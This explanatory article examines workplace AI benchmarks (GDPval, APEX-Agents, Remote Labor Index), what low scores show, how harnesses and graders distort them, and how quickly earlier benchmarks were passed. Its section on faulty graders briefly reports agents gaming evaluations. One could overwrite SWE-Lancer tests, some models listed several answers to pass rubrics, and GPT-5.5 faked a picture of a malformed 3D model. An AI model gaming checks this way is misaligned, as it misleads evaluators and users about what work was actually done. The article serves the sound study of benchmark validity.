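# Do AI failures on workplace benchmarks predict performance at work, and how long do the failures last?

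## What is a workplace benchmark, and what does a score on one mean?

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many older benchmarks look like school exams, with short questions that each have one right answer. A workplace benchmark takes its tasks from an occupation. Bankers, lawyers, accountants or designers write the tasks or supply jobs they have already done for a client, and the AI system has to produce the spreadsheet, memo or drawing that a professional would produce.

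Most of the systems that take these tests are agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, code and email. For example, it might open a folder, read a spreadsheet, run a calculation and use the result to choose the next step. To do this, the model needs a harness, which is the software that gives it tools and instructions and limits its time or steps. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. So "GPT-5.2 scored 23%" means that GPT-5.2 scored 23% with a particular harness and set of limits.

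### Building the test

Building a workplace benchmark starts with recruiting professionals, and the requirements can be fairly strict. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an OpenAI benchmark, required professionals to have at least four years in their occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They averaged 14 years of experience. These professionals write the tasks, each with a prompt and usually some files to work from.

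They also produce a reference answer, the finished piece of work that a competent professional would hand in. A reference answer shows that the task is possible with the materials given. It also lets the makers test their grader, which should pass a correct answer. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran their automatic grader on all 480 reference answers, and it passed every one. They also asked experts who had never seen the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch. They found a minor fault in the prompt, scoring criteria or labels of 10% of those tasks, and corrected similar faults across the rest of the set.

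A benchmark's makers can grade the work in three ways. Ordinary code can check an exact number or whether a program runs, but it works poorly for a legal memo that two good lawyers would word differently. Human experts can judge the memo, but slowly. Each comparison in GDPval took them more than an hour on average. A second AI model can grade the work more cheaply against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written by the professionals, but the makers then have to check its grades against those of human graders.

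### GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate at launch, 47.6%. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

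APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and test material for AI. Small teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a client project, sending each other emails and building real spreadsheets and slide decks. This produced 33 simulated projects, which Mercor calls "worlds", with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks set in these worlds, 160 for each profession, which they estimated at 1.8 hours of work each. A judge model grades the agent's output against a rubric of one to ten criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

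The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and browser games. Most are jobs that freelancers had already completed. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the brief, the input files and the human deliverable for each project. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. Their headline measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent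 at launch, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, though agreement is easy when nearly all the AI work is clearly unacceptable, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work improves.

The launch scores of 47.6%, 24.0% (for APEX-Agents) and 2.5% can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks have different tasks, graders and standards for success.

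### One APEX-Agents task, from prompt to grade

The example task in Vidgen et al. comes from investment banking. A colleague asks for the P/E ratio of KVUE to two decimal places. KVUE is the ticker for Kenvue, a consumer health company, and the P/E ratio is the share price divided by earnings per share. The colleague wants the share price implied by the DCF model, a spreadsheet that values a company by forecasting its cash flows and discounting them to the present. For earnings, the colleague wants the diluted figure from the annual financials dated 23 December 2025. Diluted earnings per share take into account shares that could be created, for example through stock options.

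The agent gets no attachments with this prompt, so it starts inside the world and has to find the right model and accounts among the project's files. At first it has only the tools for finding other tools and for keeping a to-do list, and it adds others, such as a spreadsheet reader or a PDF search, as it goes. It repeatedly looks at the current state, reasons about the next action and calls a tool. Under its standing instructions, it must calculate with exact values and may not ask for clarification. It has no web search. The run ends when the agent submits its answer, but counts as a failure if it goes past 250 steps.

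The rubric for this task has one criterion, that the reply gives the ratio as 32.38. The judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the prompt, the reply, a log of any files the agent changed, and the criterion, but not the steps the agent took. It returns "Met" or "Not met" with a short explanation. An agent that finds both files and sets up the division correctly but uses earnings for the wrong year scores zero, the same as an agent that never opened a file. Rounding the share price to the nearest cent before dividing can also change the ratio's second decimal. The judge is fairly reliable at this narrow task, having agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 criterion grades.

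Only 92 of the 480 tasks have a single criterion. The legal tasks average between four and five, and tend to require both the right conclusion and particular reasons for it. *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*, a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana, quotes one legal task at length. In it, a company's engineers sent logs containing personal data from Europe to an American vendor during an outage. The agent must work out whether the company's own policies let it treat the export as lawful under Article 49 of the EU's data protection law. The answer is yes, but the agent has to read both the policies and the law to reach it.

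### The scoring measures

Each agent in the launch study attempted every task eight times, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In the measures below, *c* is the number of those eight runs on which an agent meets every criterion of a given task.

- Pass@1 is the average of *c*/8 over all tasks. It is the chance that a single run on a randomly chosen task passes.
- Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@8 counts the tasks where *c* is 1 or more.
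- Pass^k is the share it completes on all *k* attempts. Pass^8 counts only the tasks where *c* is 8.
- The mean rubric score is the average share of criteria met, so it gives credit for partly correct work.

An agent can have a high mean rubric score and still fail most tasks. Suppose a task has four required criteria and an agent has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. On average it meets 80% of the criteria, but it meets all four, and so passes the task, only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). With ten criteria, it would have the same mean score but pass only 11% of the time.

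These are the launch results that Vidgen and colleagues reported for the original version of APEX-Agents in January 2026.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
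| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Pass@1 score, but its lead over the second-place model was too small to be statistically significant.

Gemini 3 Flash's row also shows that real criteria are not independent. It met 39.5% of them. If they were independent, it would pass a four-criterion task about 2% of the time, but it passed 24% of its runs. It tended to get a task entirely right or entirely wrong. It met no criteria on 40.3% of runs, earned partial credit on 32.6%, and ran out of steps on 3.2%.

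Repeated runs follow the same pattern. If Gemini 3 Flash had a 24% chance of passing each task on every attempt, it would have passed about 89% of tasks at least once in eight runs (Pass@8) and almost none on all eight (Pass^8). It actually passed 13% on all eight runs, failed 63% on all eight, and had mixed results on 23%. Its success therefore depended heavily on the task, which is missing from the comparison Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, made when he told TechCrunch that the best agents were like an intern who gets it right a quarter of the time.

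Which measure matters depends on how the agent will be used. Anthropic suggests Pass@k for tools where one good result is enough, and Pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time. Publishers do not always use the same measure throughout. The launch paper ranks agents by Pass@1, while Mercor's later web page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* names the mean rubric score as its primary measure. For the January leader, the two scores differ by more than 15 points. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

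The human level on a rubric test is unknown until someone measures it, so it can't be assumed to be 100%. Vidgen and colleagues report that their experts took 1.37 hours on average on the 96 check tasks, but they don't give the experts' pass rate. Mercor did measure a human level for a sister benchmark in accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 junior accountants hired to do simplified versions of its tasks averaged about 37%. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing models directly with professionals. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so its win-or-tie rate would be 50% plus half the share of ties.

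Publishing a benchmark changes what later scores on it mean. Once the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged GDPval the closest of the three benchmarks to saturation in February 2026, with a top score of 74%, compared with 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

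Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, which lets the model do well by recall. Mercor put all 480 tasks online with their rubrics and reference answers, and forbids training on them on its dataset page. Benchmark developers usually protect against contamination with held-out tasks, which they keep from the developers of the model being tested. Mazeika and colleagues released 10 projects and kept 230 private for this reason. OpenAI kept 1,100 GDPval tasks private, but because it develops models itself, those tasks are held out only from its competitors.

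### What a failing score is evidence for

Reports of a low score tend to treat three claims as one: that the system failed these tasks, that it cannot do this kind of work, and that nobody should deploy it. In the TechCrunch article, every AI lab is "getting a failing grade" on APEX-Agents, and a few paragraphs later no model is ready to take over as an investment banker. Mercor's own announcement, *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026), made the same jump, from a success rate under 25% to "No model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end". Urwin's *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents* (2026), published the next month, was based on the same results. The habit continued in July with PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), about a new benchmark from UC Berkeley.

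It is well established that Gemini 3 Flash failed most of the APEX-Agents tasks. It attempted each of the 480 tasks eight times, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 20.7% to 27.3%. This result applies to that model in Mercor's harness, where it could not search the web or ask questions.

Saying that AI agents cannot do banking or legal work is a much larger claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging what AI evaluations can support, separates claims about a criterion, which a test can measure fairly directly, from claims about a construct, an underlying ability that nobody can observe directly. "Can do legal work" is closer to a construct. Supporting a claim about it with a score requires showing that the tasks resemble the work and that the failures came from the model rather than the test. The claim also needs a date, since by September 2026 the best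 Pass@1 on a revised version of APEX-Agents was 68.6% (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026).

A high benchmark score doesn't reliably show how a model would perform at work either. TechCrunch suggested that a model able to answer the legal questions reliably could replace many working lawyers. Brand and Burnham argue that even high scores on all three tests would not mean end-to-end automation, because the tasks are self-contained and the instructions arrive complete. Settling the question would take evidence of predictive validity, which is how closely scores on a test match a separate measure of performance on the job. That requires collecting results from workplaces as well as benchmark scores.

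Whether to deploy a system depends on facts outside its benchmark score, such as what it costs to check the output and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert could save time and money by trying the model first, reviewing the result and doing the job by hand if the result was no good. They found this even though every model they had tested lost more than half of its comparisons with professionals. A firm that planned to send the model's work straight to clients would have to interpret the same results very differently.

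## How much of a low score comes from the test and not from the model?

In February 2026 the top scores were about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on the last two, which both measure how many professional tasks a model completes. Much of the difference between those two scores must therefore come from the tests.

### Why three tests gave 74%, 30% and 4%

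Brand and Burnham compared the three benchmarks for the research institute Epoch AI. These are the differences most likely to affect the scores.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Office documents | Short text replies | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | What the task needs, among many irrelevant files | Only what the task needs |
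| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder for models | Mostly real freelance jobs |
| Standard of success | As good as a professional's work, or better | Every rubric criterion met | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't explain why scores differ between benchmarks. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score. Length doesn't predict failure within the Remote Labor Index either. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped projects by how long they had taken a human, newer models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional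 does quickly.

The output medium explains more of the low score. One Remote Labor Index project, for example, requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations. Brand and Burnham note that models were generally weaker with images and sound than with text. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. The few successes at launch were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. The researchers had also left out the content writing category because AI could already do many of those projects, so the 4% score excludes much of the freelance work that is easiest for a language model.

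GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have fairly similar standards of success, so grading alone is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between their scores. APEX-Agents is stricter in a different way because its grading is all-or-nothing, which put the top model at launch about 15 points lower on Pass@1 than on mean rubric score. The agent also has to search through duplicate files and half-finished projects without web access. Nobody has varied these features one at a time across the three benchmarks, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 74%, 30% and 4% scores comes from the test and how much from the model.

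### Choosing tasks that models fail

While the professionals were writing tasks for APEX-Agents, they could run them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, look at the answers and revise the task. Vidgen and colleagues say this allowed contributors "to adversarially iterate". Tasks revised this way are not a fair sample of the job. There are still good reasons to revise them, since a task that every model passes costs money to write and can't separate one model from another.

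Suppose a bank has 1,000 analyst tasks. A model always passes 500 of them, always fails 300, and passes the other 200 half the time, so it succeeds on 60% of the bank's tasks. A benchmark maker runs the model once on every task and keeps only the failures. That leaves the 300 tasks the model always fails and about 100 of those it passes half the time. If the maker runs the model again on these 400 tasks, the model will pass about 50 of them and score about 12.5%.

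A second model might also do 60% of the bank's work but fail on different tasks. It would have an advantage on this benchmark because the maker removed only the tasks the first model could do. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the second model would score 60%.

The launch results for APEX-Agents look a little like this. The three models available to the task writers all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. The two highest scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not available to them, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro by more than five points. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text models read and write) as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was also unavailable to the task writers, and it scored lower than all five of the other models.

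The real filter was probably weaker than the one in the example, since the paper describes no rule that a model had to fail a task for it to be included. Brand and Burnham could not tell how unrepresentative the process had made the tasks. To find out, Mercor would have to test the same models on a random sample of tasks from working bankers, lawyers and consultants.

The other two benchmarks have less of this problem. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories of work but did not drop individual projects for being solved by a model. OpenAI filtered GDPval's tasks only mildly, for example by requiring that a task look like substantially more than five minutes' work. Still, developers often calibrate benchmarks against what earlier AI could do rather than against human performance, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists this practice among the reasons why benchmark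 results and economic effects diverge.

### Time limits, software and broken tools

The first Remote Labor Index tests gave agents few resources. The computer-use harness, in which an agent operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard, ended a session after one hour by default. The average project had taken a freelancer 29 hours. Agents spent an average of $2.34 on each deliverable, while the human versions had cost $632.60.

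The software was also a poor fit. Brand and Burnham point out that the desktop ran Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. A second harness, which agents operated through typed commands, pushed them towards particular image, speech and video generators. Videos made with the video generator had its weaknesses, such as garbled lettering. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with typed commands and 0.8% with the desktop, a difference of only about two projects out of 240.

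More time did not help much at first. Before testing Claude Opus 4.5, the team extended the one-hour time limit considerably and installed more software. Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%, or about nine projects, according to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed about five under the old conditions. The better model may account for some of the four extra projects, so the one-hour limit can't have lowered scores much.

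Less than a year after the benchmark's release, the Center for AI Safety reported results from a much larger overhaul. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, because the first agent tended to overrate its own output. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

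The researchers changed the models and the harness at the same time and didn't run an old model in the new harness, so we can't tell from these results how much the harness contributed. The model clearly mattered, though. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same software, although it had a larger budget to cover its higher prices. Even with this help, the best agent failed on 84% of projects.

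Brand and Burnham counted 79 tools in the APEX-Agents harness, many of which only wrapped standard Python packages. A model that already knew the packages had to learn a new syntax for them and decide which tools to load. Across the 30,720 runs in the launch study, agents made about 200,000 calls just to add tools, or six or seven per run, more than for anything else except code execution.

Mercor later measured what faults in the harness could cost. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how engineers prepared an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for training on tasks like those in APEX-Agents. Before starting, they went through records of the untrained model's runs to separate its own mistakes from those the harness had caused. They found several faults:

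- Some Python packages were missing, and agents wasted many turns finding out what was installed.
- The PowerPoint tool returned an empty result after every call, even when the edit had worked.
- The PDF reader flattened each page into a single stream of text, which scrambled tables with several columns.

The engineers fixed or worked around these faults. They also added help, such as a reminder to finish when the model was running out of room for text and a second chance after a malformed tool call. Without any training, the model's mean reward (its average grade across runs) rose from 22.74% to 28.69%, so these changes account for about a fifth of the new score. Mercor estimates that a full pass through the training data on the unrepaired harness would have raised the reward by about as much.

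This is the cleanest measurement of a harness effect among these benchmarks, because the model stayed the same. It doesn't transfer exactly to the launch scores, because mean reward is a different measure from Pass@1 and a stronger model might have easily worked around a broken PowerPoint tool.

The launch study's 250-step limit made less difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached it on 3.2% of runs, so its score could not have passed 27.2% even if all of those runs had succeeded. The limit stopped 29.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs, but Vidgen and colleagues found that an agent still working at that point was typically stuck in a loop.

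### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

Sometimes a model fails because the task is impossible or the grader rejects a correct answer. A model can also pass without having the ability being tested or completing the task, though this gets less attention in arguments about low scores. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for a sound result. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass the work if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

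Most of the new errors that they measured made agents look better than they were:

- τ-bench tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is to leave the booking alone. An agent that did nothing at all passed those tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.
- SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs. The tests sat in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
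- KernelBench checks code written for graphics chips. It varied the numbers fed into the code but not their arrangement in memory, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.
- OSWorld had the opposite fault. Of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, 13 had broken because the websites had changed since the benchmark came out. One leading agent's score on that section was 28 points too low as a result.

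Software benchmarks with human-checked tests have similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues note that SWE-bench Verified accepted some incorrect bug fixes. These findings don't establish an error rate for GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index, which were not among the ten benchmarks examined. But because defects can raise scores, finding one is no reason to assume that models are better than their scores.

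In their own check of APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues found minor faults in 10% of tasks and corrected them. Even if they had missed all of these faults and each had made a task impossible, excluding those tasks would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 24% to about 27%. A minor fault in a prompt or label usually wouldn't make a task impossible.

The APEX-Agents judge model wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met. If an agent has to satisfy every criterion and the errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria has about a 7% chance of failing (1 − 0.981⁴). The judge also wrongly accepted 1.3% of the criteria that an answer had not met.

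Mercor found a more serious weakness in July 2026. Some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, and the original rubrics checked only that the correct answer was among them. When Bennett and colleagues revised the benchmark, the Pass@1 of some older models was over 20% lower with a stricter judge than with one that ignored the extra answers.

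Mazeika and colleagues rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects from the Remote Labor Index and found no case in which human evaluators had wrongly preferred the freelancer's work to the AI's. A sample of that size is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the true top score at launch could have been several times the published 2.5%, though still under 10%. The researchers also rechecked every project that evaluators had passed, which should have removed most errors in the AI's favour.

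An AI judge would have scored the models much higher than human evaluators did. The Center for AI Safety built one, adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier agents, and then used it to grade two newer models. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. The picture looked good, but the 3D model was malformed, and a judge had to open the file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so its scores would be useful for tracking progress.

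GDPval has a smaller problem of this kind. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks are set in a period that has since passed, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent with web access may be able to look up what happened.

### Two experts, two sets of files

Someone also has to decide which files an agent gets. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) tested how much this decision matters. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company's files and permissions from records it had donated. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company. For each task, the experts separately picked the files they thought an agent would need. Three models then attempted the tasks under three conditions: with one expert's selection, with the other's, and with everything the relevant employee could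 have seen.

The experts selected a median of nine items, while some employees had access to 775 files. Agents met 76.7% of the rubric criteria with the selected files and 68.0% when they had to search through everything. They scored lower in the full search because they missed evidence; the extra files did not seem to confuse them. Agents found what they needed for 90.4% of criteria in the small sets and 72.8% in the full ones. Once they had found it, they did about equally well in both (82.7% and 84.2%).

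So scores on tasks with tidy files tend to overstate how well a model would do in a real company. This applies more to GDPval, whose task writers supply the necessary files, than to APEX-Agents, whose agents have to search a project folder. The one exception among the eight tasks was about defending a validation decision. Agents scored 13 points lower on it with the experts' files, possibly because the experts had left out records that helped explain the evidence.

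Swapping one expert's files for the other's on the same task changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 points, up or down. By comparison, the best and worst of the three models were 19.8 points apart when they had the full set of files. A 6.6-point change is substantial for a single task, but some of it may be chance. Agents vary from run to run, and each expert's version of a task had only six runs, so the average change would be above zero even if the two selections were equally good.

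The changes also largely cancelled out. Over all eight tasks, one expert's selections raised the pass rate by 9.1 points compared with the full files, and the other's by 8.2. If that pattern holds elsewhere, individual experts' quirks would barely change the overall score of a benchmark like APEX-Agents, which had 256 contributors. The effect of a policy that all contributors follow, such as always supplying a tidy folder, would not cancel out. Hua and Lian studied only one company, and the 95% interval for the gap in pass rate between selected and full files runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

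### What would a professional score?

Even with a sound benchmark and a good harness, a score of 24% is hard to interpret if nobody knows what a human would get. The obvious way to find out is to give professionals the same prompts, files and time as the model, and have the same judge grade all the work without knowing who did it. Vidgen and colleagues came close to this when they checked APEX-Agents, but they didn't publish the experts' scores.

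Junior accountants averaged 37% in Mercor's accounting study, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement. A model with the same score would have matched them, although a news report could easily have described it as failing nearly two-thirds of the work. It would be wrong to apply the 37% figure to APEX-Agents, because the accounting study covered a different subject and used simplified tasks, and people with ten years' experience might have done much better.

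The standard for each project on the Remote Labor Index is one freelancer's deliverable, which the researchers selected as a successful example. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes produce something worse, so human freelancers would score below 100%. Evaluators made some allowance for this, since they were told not to penalise the AI for small flaws or missing minor components if the human deliverable had similar ones. We don't know how often another competent freelancer would pass, but it is surely far more than 4% of the time.

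An employer can also set the standard directly. Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch expects of human work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October 2026. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Because the tasks came from Epoch's ordinary work, it is harder to attribute the shortfall to researchers looking for tasks that models fail. However, Epoch is one small research organisation, and an employer's standard is not a measured human score.

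### Difficulty that belongs to the job

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that the tests are hard in the same ways that work is hard. Real folders contain old drafts, and a real client rejects a floor plan that doesn't match the sketch. A valuation with one wrong input is wrong, however good the other steps were. Tidier files or partial credit would raise the scores but make the tests less like work.

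This is a good reply to complaints about cluttered files and strict grading, and the WorkWorlds results support it. It doesn't answer complaints about a PowerPoint tool that returns no output when it succeeds, or about a one-hour limit on a 29-hour project, since a client saving hundreds of dollars would let the agent run overnight. It only partly answers the complaint that benchmarks select hard tasks. Banking does include hard tasks, and a benchmark made of them is useful for comparing models, but its score isn't the share of a banker's work that a model can do.

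In a rough calculation with generous assumptions, correcting for the measured faults raises Gemini 3 Flash's score on APEX-Agents from 24% to about 41%, so the model still fails most of the tasks. The score rises to 27.2% if every run stopped by the step limit would have passed, and to about 29% if the judge also failed 7% of perfect answers. Treating one task in ten as impossible brings it to about 32%. It reaches about 41% if repairs to the harness would also help as much, in proportion, as they helped Mercor's untrained model.

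That calculation leaves out vague instructions. Bennett and colleagues report that clearer tasks raised scores overall in the September revision, but they also changed the judge and the tools and did not publish separate figures for each change. Few impossible tasks can remain in the revised set, because Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now lists a top score of 84.2%.

Most of the largest errors that later checks have measured raised models' scores, including one by an AI judge that nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score. In the other direction, broken tasks lowered one agent's score on part of OSWorld by 28 points, and harness faults lowered the score of Mercor's untrained model by about six. The bank example suggests that selection could matter more than either, and repairing the tools or the grader wouldn't correct it.

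## How quickly have AI systems passed earlier benchmarks that were thought hard?

A low benchmark score can be accurate and still go out of date quickly. In April 2018 a group of researchers released GLUE, a set of nine tests of how well a program understands English sentences. The best program scored about 69 out of 100, while ordinary people scored 87.1. By June 2019 a program had scored 88.4. The researchers had released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, that May, and programs passed the human score on it in January 2021.

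### The record since 2018

The table covers GLUE, SuperGLUE and the best-known hard benchmarks that followed. Developers have largely stopped reporting scores on the first two, so those rows end when a program first beat the human score. The rows for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 end in June 2026, and the rest run to September or November.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Early score | Latest score | Months between |
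|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Judging the meaning of sentences | About 69 (April 2018) | 88.4 (June 2019) | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder reading and inference | 71.5 (May 2019) | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% (September 2020) | Above 88% (November 2026) | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 38.8% (November 2023) | 96.0% (September 2026) | 34 |
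| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 33.2% (August 2024) | 95.5% (June 2026) | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Original problems in advanced mathematics | Under 2% (November 2024) | 87%, version 2 (June 2026) | 19 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 13% (October 2025) | 97.6%, version 2 (September 2026) | 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions across academic subjects | 8%, no tools (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 |
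| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles with an unstated rule | About 20% (May 2020) | 98.5% (September 2026) | 76 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles in the same format | Under 5% (March 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Small games without instructions | 0.50% (spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on harness (September 2026) | About 6 |

The last column can overstate how long a benchmark stayed hard. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, 30 months after the test came out. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) puts today's leading models only a little higher, above 88%. Developers have moved on to other tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which is the source of most of the September scores, lists no results for MMLU or SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) lists a SWE-bench Verified score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

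### Scores that don't compare

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam for a model with tools, but the early score was for a model without them. Vellum lists 60.9% without tools for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, so the rise without tools is about 53 points instead of 66. Tools also help some models more than others. In June, they added 5.5 points to Mythos 5's score and 10.8 to GPT-5.5's.

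Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, audited the problems in 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Digital Applied (2026), and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board afterwards. So part of the rise in the table comes from corrections to the test.

Tier 4 scores give a rough idea of how much of the gain could come from fixing faulty problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the old version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one. Suppose that 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and unsolvable. GPT-5.2 Pro would then have solved 31 of every 58 sound problems, or about 53%. The remaining gap of about 35 points would have to come from Fable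 5 being a better model.

ARC-AGI-3 has the largest harness effect of any test in the table. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the ARC tests, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the second harness.

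TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the new model's 62.7% on that same harness. ARC Prize prefers a plain harness because it exposes a model's weaknesses and treats every developer alike. Someone choosing a product might reasonably care more about the 99.9%, since OpenAI's customers can use the same features.

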